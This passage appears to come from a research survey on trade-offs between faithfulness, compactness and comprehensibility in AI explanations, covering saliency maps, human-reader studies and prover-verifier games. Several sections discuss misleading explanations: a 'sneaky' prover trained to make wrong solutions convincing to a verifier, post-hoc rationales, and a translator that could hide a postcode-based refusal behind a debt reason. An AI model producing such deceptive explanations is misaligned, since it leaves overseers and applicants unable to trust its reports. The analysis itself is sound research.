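For the ReLU network, SmoothGrad's graininess and gap add up to 0.390, and so do GradCAM's. The sums must match because the gap is the change in graininess. The trade-off between these two scores therefore follows from their definitions, and no method could score well on both for this network. A map with the right graininess would have no gap even if it highlighted the wrong part of the picture. Mehrpanah and colleagues start from a better definition, the squared distance between the gradients of the network and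 those of the smoother function, but they usually can't compute it because the methods don't define the smoother function.

The comparison between the networks is more informative. Rounding off ReLU nearly halved the graininess of the raw gradient, which involves no substitute function. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training both networks at 60% accuracy to make the comparison fair. When they let training run until it levelled off, networks with more rounding were less accurate, so some of the loss that comes with a smooth explanation had moved to the model's performance. The size of the gap also depends on the network. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, GradCAM's gap was 0.130 for a standard convolutional network and 0.041 for a transformer.

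Smoothness is only one idea of what makes a heat map easy to read. Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*, measure its shape. They keep the fifth of the pixels with the strongest values and join them by the shortest possible tree of straight lines. The score is

number of pixels / (length of the tree × √area)

multiplied by a constant, where the area is that of the smallest convex shape around all the pixels. Scattered pixels need a longer tree and a larger shape, so they score lower. Counting pixels could not distinguish these maps, since all of them keep the same number.

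On 250 photographs, GradCAM averaged 265 for one network and 198 for another, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients stayed between 116 and 122 for every network tested. Compactness did not correlate consistently with a faithfulness score based on removing pixels, or with whether the map highlighted the right object. *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (2023) reports a similar result using a simpler measure of compactness, the share of pixels whose importance is at most 5% of the maximum. SmoothGrad scored 80% and did poorly on correctness, while Relevance Propagation scored only 48% and did well.

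Mesgari and colleagues have not yet tested their score on people, and they acknowledge that it favours blobs. When they blurred one map by increasing amounts, the score peaked at 308, with much more blur than they thought looked best. By their formula, a plain disc covering a fifth of the picture, drawn without using the network at all, would score about 317, which is higher than the average for any method they tried.

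### Explanations made of concepts

In *UFO*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to adjust faithfulness and understandability separately. They explained a network that recognises scenes, such as bedrooms and kitchens, with a weighted sum of 16 or 32 concepts such as "bed". To vary faithfulness, they trained the explanation to match either all of the network's output scores or only its top prediction. To vary understandability, they let each concept be a yes/no label, a probability or any number, assuming that people find yes/no labels easiest.

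They then measured the distance between the outputs of the explanation and the network, where lower is better. These are the results for explanations trained to match all the scores:

| Task | Concepts as yes/no labels | Concepts as any number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indoor or outdoor | 4.20 | 0.93 |
| 16 groups of scenes | 2.95 | 1.26 |
| Individual scenes | 4.12 | 2.20 |

The easier format was about 2 to 4.5 times further from the network, though not in every case. On the indoor/outdoor task, probabilities (6.79) did worse than yes/no labels. When the explanation had to match only the top choice, yes/no labels (7.13) came closer to the network than unrestricted numbers (15.08), but those explanations weren't trained to reduce the distance that the test measures.

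It's also doubtful that the more faithful explanations mean what they appear to mean. With yes/no labels, the three most important concepts for "bedroom" were bed, building and pillow, with building counting against it. With unrestricted numbers, they were wardrobe, pitcher and flag. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that a concept's number can carry other information, perhaps about concepts that have no label. The number for "flag" may then improve the match with the network by carrying information unrelated to flags, which would mislead anyone who takes the label literally. If so, this makes the unrestricted format harder to understand in a more serious way than its decimals do, and the distance score can't detect the problem.

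### Explaining in English

Companies that serve customers in many languages often want explanations in English for their own staff. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the evidence a model cites. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. The models had to choose a label, copy out the words that supported it and write an explanation, either in the language of the text or in English. The cited words stayed in the original language in both cases.

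Banerjee and colleagues compared these words with evidence marked by people, scoring the overlap from 0 to 1. Their comprehensiveness score is the share of labels that change when the cited words are hidden. Their sufficiency score is the share that stay the same when only the cited words remain, so higher is better here, unlike in *ERASER*. The table averages their figures over four languages and two models for each task:

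| Task | Change in comprehensiveness | Change in sufficiency | Change in overlap with human evidence | Overlap rose in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | −0.11 | +0.08 | +0.08 | 6 of 8 cases |
| Checking facts | −0.24 | +0.15 | +0.01 | 6 of 8 cases |
| Detecting hate speech | −0.08 | +0.06 | −0.02 | 4 of 8 cases |

Comprehensiveness fell in all 24 combinations of task, language and model, and the fall was statistically significant in 19. The largest fall was for Qwen on fact-checking in Hindi, from 0.579 to 0.101, while the overlap rose from 0.197 to 0.243. Task accuracy never changed by more than 0.01, so the models seem to have processed the texts equally well in both conditions.

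The exceptions matter because they don't fit the supposed trade-off between plausibility and faithfulness. On Chinese fact-checking, explaining in English lowered both overlap and comprehensiveness for both models. The same often happened with hate speech. In one Chinese example, Llama's Chinese explanation cited the slur, but its English explanation left it out and cited the general hostility around it.

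Sufficiency rose in all 24 combinations, so one of the two faithfulness scores improved every time. Banerjee and colleagues interpret lower comprehensiveness with higher sufficiency as a sign of after-the-fact justification, in which the model cites words that support the label neatly but that it didn't need. That is plausible, but the scores would also move this way if a model asked for English simply changed its label less often, whichever words were hidden, even if the cited words were just as good. Hiding the same number of random words would help to distinguish the two explanations.

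None of the scores measures whether the staff can read the explanations, which is the main reason for writing them in English. Overlap with human evidence is closer to a measure of plausibility. It correlated at 0.67 with how convincing human raters found the explanations.

### Limits of explanation or limits of the methods?

A measured trade-off may only reflect training that stopped short of the best result, as with Lee and colleagues' translation models. For sparse autoencoders, part of the trade-off is certain without any experiment, because allowing more active features can't worsen the best possible reconstruction with a given dictionary. The measured curves are less conclusive. With fewer than 100 active features, Karvonen and colleagues found clear differences between designs, and the original ReLU version did worst, so its curve reflected a limit of the method. Between 100 and 500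 active features, most designs performed about equally well. They might be close to a real limit, but they all rebuild the activation by adding up dictionary entries, so the limit could be specific to that approach.

The definition of the automated interpretability score does not guarantee that a feature is easier to label when fewer others are active. The score and reconstruction both improved when the dictionary grew.

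The loss from explaining in English is avoidable, at least as Banerjee and colleagues measure it. A model could choose its evidence and write its explanation in Hindi, and a translation program could then turn the explanation into English. The cited words would be the same as in the Hindi condition, so comprehensiveness would be the same too, and the staff could still read the explanation. The translation might introduce errors, but a bilingual reader could check for them against the Hindi text.

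## What do studies with human readers show?

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) tested explanations of a program that recommends songs. The researchers shared the common expectation that people do best with a medium amount of explanation, enough to inform them without overloading them. Seventeen people with no background in computer science each listened to up to eight recommended songs, with explanations on paper. After each song, they said why they thought the program had picked it.

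The program used what people with similar taste had played to find artists, and a vote of 100 decision trees to choose songs. Kulesza and colleagues separately varied two sides of faithfulness. Soundness is how true each statement in an explanation is, and completeness is how much of the program the explanation covers. They lowered soundness by describing a single tree, or a tree with only one question, instead of the 100 trees. They lowered completeness by leaving out some of the similar listeners, the overview of the whole process and, in the least complete version, the program's certainty.

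They scored understanding from 0 to 10 by counting a reader's correct statements and subtracting the incorrect ones:

| Soundness | Completeness | Understanding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | Three of the four highest scores |
| Low | High | Second-highest average |
| Medium | Medium | Mostly among the lowest scores |
| High | Low | Among the lowest scores |

The most sound and complete version of the explanation did best, and the intermediate version did badly. Soundness helped only when the explanation was also complete. Readers of the accurate but complicated page about the 100 trees voiced more than twice as many doubts and questions as other readers (7.0 against 3.3 per person).

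Each version had only four or five readers, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The scoring also favoured the complete versions, because it gave points for describing the process correctly and only those versions included an overview of it. Still, the study is a reason to doubt that shortening an explanation always makes it easier to understand.

### What slows a reader down

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how different ways of lengthening a rule list affect the time people need to use it. They wrote rules by hand for recommending food or medicine to imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants applied the rules to a new case, checked a recommendation, or worked out whether a change in the facts would alter the recommendation. The rules didn't describe a real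 model, and an answer was correct if it followed from them, so the experiment measured comprehension separately from faithfulness.

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 367 who did well enough on practice questions. These are the estimated effects on the time needed for a correct answer:

| Change to the rules | Extra seconds, medicine | Extra seconds, food |
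| --- | --- | --- |
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more item in each line's recommendation | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Defining the concepts separately, under a name | 13.0 | 7.9 |

New concepts slowed readers down in both domains. The effects of length were statistically significant in only one, and the effect of repetition was not significant. By these estimates, going from two lines to ten adds 8 to 9 seconds, and going from one new concept to five adds about 24 seconds.

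The most surprising result, in the last row of the table, is that Lage and colleagues' readers were faster when each rule spelled out a concept in full than when the rules used a term defined separately. For example, the bank's rule list might define "overstretched" as "debt above 40% of income, or a missed payment", and then use the word in several rules. The definition makes those rules shorter, but the researchers suggest that separate definitions may make a list harder to scan.

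This result might not hold for a loan officer who uses the same list every day. In the experiment, each question was about a different alien, so participants had little to gain from learning a term. The officer would have to learn "overstretched" only once and could then benefit from the shorter rules for years.

None of the changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think this is why participants responded to any difficulty by taking longer. Extra lines slowed participants down but did not demonstrably cause more errors, at least up to ten lines and among people who had already shown they could do the task.

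### A perfectly faithful formula

Length had a clearer effect on accuracy in an experiment that required mental arithmetic. For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues recruited 1,250 people on Mechanical Turk. They asked 998 of them to guess what price a model would predict for apartments in New York, and the other 252 to estimate the prices without a model. The model was a weighted sum of either two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Both versions gave the same rounded predictions for all the ordinary apartments in the test. Some of the 998 saw the weights, while others saw only the inputs and had to learn from examples of the model's predictions.

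People who saw the two-input formula guessed most accurately, while those who saw the eight-input formula did worse than even those who saw no formula. Both formulas described the model exactly, so the longer one made readers' predictions less accurate without being any less faithful. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues hadn't registered a hypothesis in advance about the comparison involving the eight-input formula, but a repeat with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same pattern.

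The extra material served different purposes in the two studies, so this result may not contradict Kulesza and colleagues'. Their fuller explanations covered parts of the program that readers would otherwise have had to guess. With the eight-input formula, readers had to do six more multiplications in their heads, and the results hardly changed the answer. Added length can help when it supplies missing information, but it can hurt when readers have to process all of it to get one number.

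### Is the best level in the middle?

To find a best level of detail, researchers need to vary how much information an explanation contains separately from how much error it has. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah did this in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff*. Along with Kulesza and colleagues' study, theirs comes closest to varying length and faithfulness independently, although they measured complexity in bits, not words.

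The information bottleneck method compresses an input X into a message Z while keeping information that helps predict another quantity, Y. It maximises I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z), so a message scores higher the more information it carries about Y and lower the more it carries about X. When β is small, the message can keep fine distinctions. As β grows, the method merges more inputs, starting with those that have similar values of Y. In one of the experiments, X was a square on a five-by-five grid, Y was the reward for entering it, and Z was the region containing it. Participants saw the regions as a coloured map.

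A made-up grid shows how this works. Suppose the central square is worth 1 point, and the reward falls by half a point with each step away from it. Complexity is I(X;Z), and distortion is the mean squared error when one predicts each square's reward from its region:

| How the map divides the 25 squares | Complexity, bits | Distortion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One region | 0 | 0.28 |
| Three regions: near, middle and far | 1.50 | 0.035 |
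| Five regions, one for each distance | 2.08 | 0 |
| Five vertical columns | 2.32 | 0.14 |

The columns carry more information about the square than the five distance regions do, but much of it doesn't help predict the reward. Sanneman and colleagues used this fact to separate complexity from distortion. They made some maps by applying the method to the true reward and others by applying it to something else, such as a square's horizontal position. The maps had between one and eight regions.

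Fifty-one people took part in the grid experiment, and 47 in a second one, in which the reward depended on a colour. After exclusions, each experiment had 45 participants, who saw two maps each. They ranked features by their importance to the reward, chose the path they thought would earn the most, and filled in a workload questionnaire. The table gives rank correlations, which are negative when one quantity falls as the other rises:

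| Reward | Distortion and ranking score | Distortion and path score | Complexity and workload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, falling with distance | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23, not significant |
| Colour, changing smoothly | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24, not significant |
| Colour, changing in steps | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18, not significant |

Understanding fell as distortion rose, and workload tended to rise with complexity. When Sanneman and colleagues pooled the data for the two rewards in each experiment and accounted for differences between participants, the effect of complexity on workload became significant in both experiments.

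For maps made from the true reward, more complexity means less distortion, so the trends suggest that the most detailed map gives the best understanding and the heaviest workload. The results therefore don't show that a middle level is best, and nobody can pick a best level without first deciding how much workload is acceptable. Sanneman and colleagues propose setting a maximum workload, finding the complexity it allows, and choosing the map with the least distortion at that complexity. In the made-up grid, three regions remove 88% of the error for 1.5 bits, and many people would stop there, judging that the remaining accuracy isn't worth the effort.

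A middle level could still be best for more complicated explanations. Eight regions on a small grid may be too few to overwhelm anyone, and a rank correlation could miss a drop in understanding at the highest level. The correlations with distortion, including the one of −0.97, partly reflect the quality of the map rather than how well people understood it, because these scores, like simulatability, depend on faithfulness as well as comprehension.

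In the grid experiment, participants saw the map in the same place where they had to choose a path. In the colour experiment, they first had to translate a map of colours into values on a separate grid, and distortion no longer had a significant effect on their paths. Sanneman and colleagues think the extra step may be one reason for the different result, along with the number of people who found the best path by luck.

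### Feeling informed

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) compared people's ratings of explanations with how well the same people could predict a model's output. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They predicted the output of classifiers that labelled film reviews as positive or negative, or used personal data to classify whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They made predictions before and after seeing explanations. The classifier was right on half the test items and wrong on the other half, so students couldn't succeed just by giving the true answer.

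Hase and Bansal compared LIME with three other methods and a combination of all four. Anchor gives a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction, Prototype shows a similar known case, and Decision Boundary shows changes that would flip the prediction. The table gives the change in students' accuracy, in percentage points, and their average rating of the explanations from 1 to 7:

| Method | Change, film reviews | Rating | Change, income | Rating |
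| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | +1.0 | 4.8 | +11.3 | 5.4 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | 3.9 | +5.0 | 5.0 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | 4.5 | +1.7 | 4.2 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | 3.9 | +5.3 | 4.6 |
| All four together | +3.8 | 4.5 | +0.3 | 5.1 |

Only LIME's gain on the income data is statistically significant here. Students also liked LIME's explanations of film reviews, but those barely helped them. The combination contained the most information and got the second-highest rating on the income data, but it produced almost no gain in accuracy. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, Prototype produced a significant gain of 9.5 points in predicting what the classifier would do with an altered input.

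Ratings did not predict whether a student would get an altered case right. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with an estimated change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so a modest connection is still possible, as Hase and Bansal acknowledge. The study is also too small to rank the methods, since the margins of error on the changes in accuracy were around 9 or 10 points. The two groupings of the results involve 20 comparisons, so we should expect about one to look significant by chance.

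One example from this study shows how a short, true explanation can fail. The classifier had called a review positive, and Anchor's explanation was a single word, "bittersweet". The students then had to predict the output for a version of the review with "teary" in place of "bittersweet" and two other words changed. The rule no longer applied, so it gave them no basis for a prediction. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this item were right.

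Longer explanations can also raise people's confidence without improving their judgement. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people and three language models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Participants read a model's answer to a question, with its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The main experiment on length involved 179 of the participants and used explanations of three lengths. The longest had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the middle ones 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words and stated only the answer and how sure the model was.

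Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They calculated how often a person gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. There was no real difference between the long explanations (54%) and the shortest (57%), which were about a hundred words shorter.

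In this experiment, each question appeared about equally often with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am not sure", regardless of the model's real confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the probability that the model had assigned to its answer. In these cases, people told right answers from wrong ones better than other participants had done with the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations, by contrast, made people more trusting without improving their judgement.

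That second result comes from selecting cases afterwards, not from a new experiment, and people's own answers did not become more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. The experiment measured whether people could judge an answer's correctness, not whether they understood why the model gave it.

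Readers' feelings about an explanation have some value as evidence. In Kulesza and colleagues' study, the readers of the least sound explanations gave the three lowest ratings for trust, and they were right to be suspicious. But they couldn't identify the problem, and rated their explanations as slightly more sound than complete when the opposite was true. They also thought the explanations were well worth the effort, and their understanding was the second best of the four groups.

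Lage and colleagues found that people's difficulty ratings closely followed how long they took. This may be partly because faster work on Mechanical Turk means higher hourly pay. Together, the studies suggest that ratings are a better measure of effort than of understanding.

### The same explanation, a different task

People best predicted the output of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' model when they could see its two-input price formula, but the formula was less helpful when the model was wrong. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored the odd layout, so its price was far too high. People who could see either version of the formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't see a formula.

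In a third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. In a fourth experiment, with 800 people, some participants saw a warning that the layout was unusual. People who saw the formula did worse again when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned.

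The effect is therefore avoidable, and it concerns people's attention rather than their ability to understand the formula. Seeing the formula also didn't make people follow the model more closely when it was right, although they would have done better to accept its prices. All four experiments tested members of the public on one topic with one simple kind of model, so professional valuers might well behave differently.

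In Lage and colleagues' study, people took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a change in the facts than to apply the rules to a new case, and they got more of them wrong. This difference was at least as large as the extra time people needed when the rules were eight lines longer. The best format may also depend on the task. Lage and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred decision trees to tables for games, and another in which people preferred tables for credit scoring and were more accurate with them.

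More recent experiments test whether a language model's explanation of its own answer helps people predict the model's behavior. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth used yes/no questions that require some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. People saw GPT-4's answer to a question and predicted its answer to an altered version, first without an explanation and then with one. The test had 50 questions, each with seven altered versions. Explanations improved people's predictions.

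Explanations can improve readers' predictions of a model by teaching them facts about the subject, without giving them insight into the model. For example, an explanation of whether a cheetah could outrun a car might include the speeds of both, which would also help a reader answer the same question about a sports car. A strong model usually gets such questions right, so a reader who learns these facts will predict its answers better even if the explanation contains nothing true about how the model reached its answer.

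Hong and Roth also ran the test with two language models as readers. Explanations raised the weaker reader's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger reader's by about 15, because the stronger one already predicted well without them. Accounts of step-by-step reasoning did no better than justifications written after the answer. If people are similar, experts will gain less from an explanation than novices because they have less to learn. But a language model may be a poor substitute for a person, and two models don't differ in the same way as an expert and a novice.

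There is less direct evidence about expertise than about tasks. Kulesza and colleagues chose people with no training in computer science, while Hase and Bansal required some because their explanations involved probabilities. The two studies also used different explanations and tests, so comparing them does not show the effect of training.

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) compares how well readers with different backgrounds interpret the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before they answer. Eighty people answered 50 multiple-choice questions about 30 such texts, in which they had to identify the steps that had causally influenced other steps. They did poorly, and their results varied little. Scientific or technical background, education, frequent use of AI and familiarity with such texts made no difference. People who thought about the questions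 for longer did no better.

The texts were in ordinary language, so the difficulty wasn't the vocabulary. The researchers conclude that people read a story into the text that differs from the computation behind it. If the text doesn't reveal which steps mattered, a better-educated reader can't work them out from it either. However, a technical degree doesn't guarantee experience in testing language models, and a specialist who could also run the model with a step removed would have a much better chance of identifying the steps that mattered.

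## Can the price of comprehensibility be lowered?

Training a language model may not require that anyone can follow such reasoning texts. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on primary-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct, became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

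### Training a model to be checked

Kirchner and colleagues' remedy is a prover-verifier game, in which a large model (the prover) learns to write solutions that a much smaller model (the verifier) can check. Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
2. The prover writes solutions in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and score highly. In the sneaky role, it earns one for solutions that are wrong and score highly.
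3. The researchers add the new solutions to the training data and train a fresh verifier for the next round.

The sneaky solutions train the verifier to find real errors. The verifier also has to be the right size. One with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute worked, while one with a ten-thousandth made training unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were hard for people to check.

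To find out whether this helps people too, Kirchner and colleagues collected nearly 16,000 judgements from 75 contractors. At the end of the prover's training, the contractors could judge its helpful solutions as well as the starting model's, although the trained prover solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the two models solved 60% and 80% of problems respectively, a legibility tax of about 20 percentage points.

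This tax is a trade-off between accuracy and comprehensibility. It does not involve faithfulness, because Kirchner and colleagues call a solution legible if a reader can tell whether it is correct, however the model arrived at it. They also suspect their figure is too pessimistic, because a single text had to serve as both the model's working and the reader's explanation. They suggest training a second model to turn the working into a readable proof.

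Kim and Lee tried this. They trained a solver only for correct answers, froze it, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions. The translator is penalised if its final answer differs from the solver's. When the solver is right, the translator earns more for a solution that the verifier finds more convincing. A sneaky translator, which knows the right answer, argues for a wrong one. These are the results on 1,024 test problems:

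| System | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| The same solver with a translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The design almost guarantees that the tax disappears, since a translator that copies the solver's final answer is exactly as accurate as the solver. It is harder to establish whether the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee observed that they generally became shorter and better structured, but didn't test them with people. The comparison with the ordinary game may also be unfair, because that game's prover had no room to work out the problem before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could have caused much of the loss in accuracy.

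### What keeps a translator faithful?

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the solver's answer, and 99.8% of their translations did. This is a much weaker condition than faithfulness to the solver's reasoning. Suppose the solver works out 6 + 7 − 4 by writing 6 + 7 = 14 and then 14 − 4 = 9, so that two mistakes cancel out. A translator that writes 6 + 7 = 13 and 13 − 4 = 9 gives a correct proof but misrepresents what the solver did. This helps someone who only wants to check the answer, but misleads anyone who wants to know whether the solver can add.

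The difference matters more for the bank, whose network might refuse an applicant because of a postcode. A translator that knows only the applicant's details and the decision could then write a clear notice that gives debt as the reason. The notice would match the final decision, and a verifier that checks whether a refusal was reasonable might well accept it. The problem is worse when the solver is wrong, because in Kim and Lee's proof the faithful translator then has the same task as the sneaky one, arguing for a wrong answer.

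One possible safeguard is to compare the translation with the solver's original reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores written reasoning separately for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether it contains all the steps a reader needs to reach the model's answer. Reasoning in a foreign language can have full coverage, and easily readable reasoning can reveal nothing about the answer. A good translator should raise legibility without changing the steps. A high coverage score for the translation alone wouldn't show that the steps are unchanged, because the translator may have added missing ones.

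The comparison also fails if the solver's written working isn't how it reached the answer. Testing the solver's behaviour avoids this problem. If a notice gives debt as the reason for a decision, someone can lower the debt in the application, run the solver again and see whether the decision changes. Training could reward a translator partly on the results of such tests, but each test requires another run of the solver, and the tests cover only the changes somebody thought to try.

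### What the reader already knows

An explanation can be shorter if it leaves out what its reader already knows, which information theorists call side information. If X is the content to convey and Y is this side information, the lowest rate falls from H(X) to H(X|Y), the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. By a classic theorem from 1973, the writer can achieve this rate for long sequences without seeing Y.

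Suppose the bank's file records whether an applicant has each of three problems: high debt, a missed payment and a short credit history. If all eight combinations are equally likely, reporting the file takes three bits. Now suppose the applicant already has a belief about each entry, and is equally likely to be right about all three or wrong about any particular one. Two bits are then enough. The bank groups the eight combinations into four pairs of opposites, such as "debt only" and "everything except debt", and reports only the pair. The applicant picks the combination in that pair that matches more of their beliefs.

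For example, suppose the file shows only debt, and the applicant expects debt and a short history. This belief differs from "debt only" in one entry and from "everything except debt" in two, so the applicant correctly chooses "debt only". But an applicant who expected all three problems would be wrong about two entries and would choose "everything except debt", which is wrong about all three. Relying on side information saves bits, but the explanation then misleads a reader who knows less than the writer assumed.

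Juba, Kalai and colleagues, in *Compression without a common prior*, calculated how much it costs to guard against this. In their model, the writer and the reader have different expectations about what the message will be. The two probabilities for any message differ by at most a factor of α, which is larger for a broader audience. The writer sends the shortest text whose intended meaning is more than α² times as likely, by the writer's own expectations, as any other meaning it could have. Every reader in the audience then decodes it correctly, and the average length is at most

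H(P) + 2 log₂ α + 2 bits

where P is the writer's distribution over messages. Going from specialists with α = 2 to a general audience with α = 32 raises this limit by eight bits per message. Braverman and Juba (2018), in *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding*, proved that the extra length is mostly unavoidable. For large α, every method that never misleads a reader needs nearly 2 log₂ α extra bits in the worst case.

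This proves that serving a less predictable reader can require a longer message. However, the proof covers only differences in expectations. It leaves out the effort of reading, because the reader in the theorem can look up any code word in a huge shared dictionary.

### Teaching a word first

If the reader doesn't have the necessary vocabulary, someone can teach it. Suppose refusal notices keep repeating the phrase "monthly debt payments above 40% of income, or a payment missed in the past year". It has 15 words, and the single word "overstretched" could replace it. If teaching the word takes a 70-word lesson, the totals are:

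| Reader | Notices read | Words using the full phrase | Words using the name, with the lesson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant | 1 | 15 | 71 |
| Loan officer in the first hour | 5 | 75 | 75 |
| Loan officer after a year | 1,000 | 15,000 | 1,070 |

In general, the lesson pays off once the number of uses exceeds its length divided by the words saved each time.

People often create such vocabulary without a formal lesson. In *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019) analysed 83 pairs of people who identified abstract shapes by typing to each other. Each shape came up six times, and the descriptions became much shorter. In a classic example from the 1960s, "the one that looks like an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" shrank to "martini". In the first round, 75% of the people receiving descriptions sent at least one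 message back, often a question, but only 4% did so in the last. That early conversation is part of the effort of learning the labels. Hawkins and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which the labels didn't carry over to a new partner, who would have to learn them from the start.

Language models don't usually shorten their messages in this way, but they can learn to. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe one of four pictures, preferring the shortest description that let another model pick the right one. In games with people, its descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter over a game, while the success rate rose by about 15%. With abstract shapes, its descriptions became 29% shorter and the success rate rose by 27%.

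In Vaduguru and colleagues' experiments, compactness and comprehensibility improved together only because the training rewarded both. When it rewarded only success, messages became 7% longer during a game, and when it rewarded only brevity, the model communicated less successfully. Listeners saw the right picture after every guess. Someone reading an explanation of a neural network rarely gets such feedback, so a misunderstood label could go unnoticed for a long time.

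Some concepts inside a model may have no human name. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people should invent words for them. It accepts that a long description in existing words may always be possible, but considers such descriptions too cumbersome to combine with other ideas. The new words need to be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative, which is the same problem as choosing the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

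In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), researchers added new words to the small model Gemma-3-4B. They adjusted only the numbers that represent each word, until including the word in a prompt produced a certain kind of answer, such as a flattering or one-sentence answer. They then asked the model to define the word and tested the definition by putting it in the prompt in place of the word. On average, the new words moved the model's behaviour 92% of the way to the target, the definitions 83%, and the best one-word synonyms 39%.

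A definition that works for a machine may not work for a person. For example, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant a single-sentence answer. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and had a similar effect on Google's larger model Gemini, but few people would guess that meaning. The word resembles a private code, except that a second model responds to it too. The test in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* replaces the reader with an independent model, so it could miss that people wouldn't understand the word.

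Teaching people a machine's concepts is possible but expensive. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, extracted unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives the details. The grandmasters attempted 12 or 16 puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted as many new puzzles based on the same concepts:

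| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, though one solved only one more puzzle than before. The puzzles varied in difficulty and there was no comparison group, so some of the gain may be due to chance or practice. The players apparently didn't learn one concept at all, that of playing for space despite having fewer pieces. The researchers had also selected concepts that another AI system could learn from examples. If it takes this much work to teach a few concepts to some of the world's best players, explanations for most readers will have to use a much smaller set of concepts.

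### Answering one question

Readers often need only part of an explanation. An applicant may want to know whether paying off a loan would have changed the decision. The answer is yes or no, which carries at most one bit, however complicated the network is. Local explanations are shorter for a similar reason.

An Activation Oracle applies this idea to activations. Denamganaï describes the oracle as a lightly retrained copy of the model under study. Researchers insert an activation into its prompt and ask about it in ordinary language. An NLA instead has to describe the whole activation, even if most of the content doesn't interest the reader.

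The reader's purpose also determines which details are useful. In one of Vaduguru and colleagues' games, the model dropped kites from its description because they didn't distinguish the picture from a similar one. A refusal notice can likewise leave out that the applicant has a job if nearly all approved applicants have one too. The shorter description works only for that comparison, and a reader comparing other pictures or applicants may need the missing detail.

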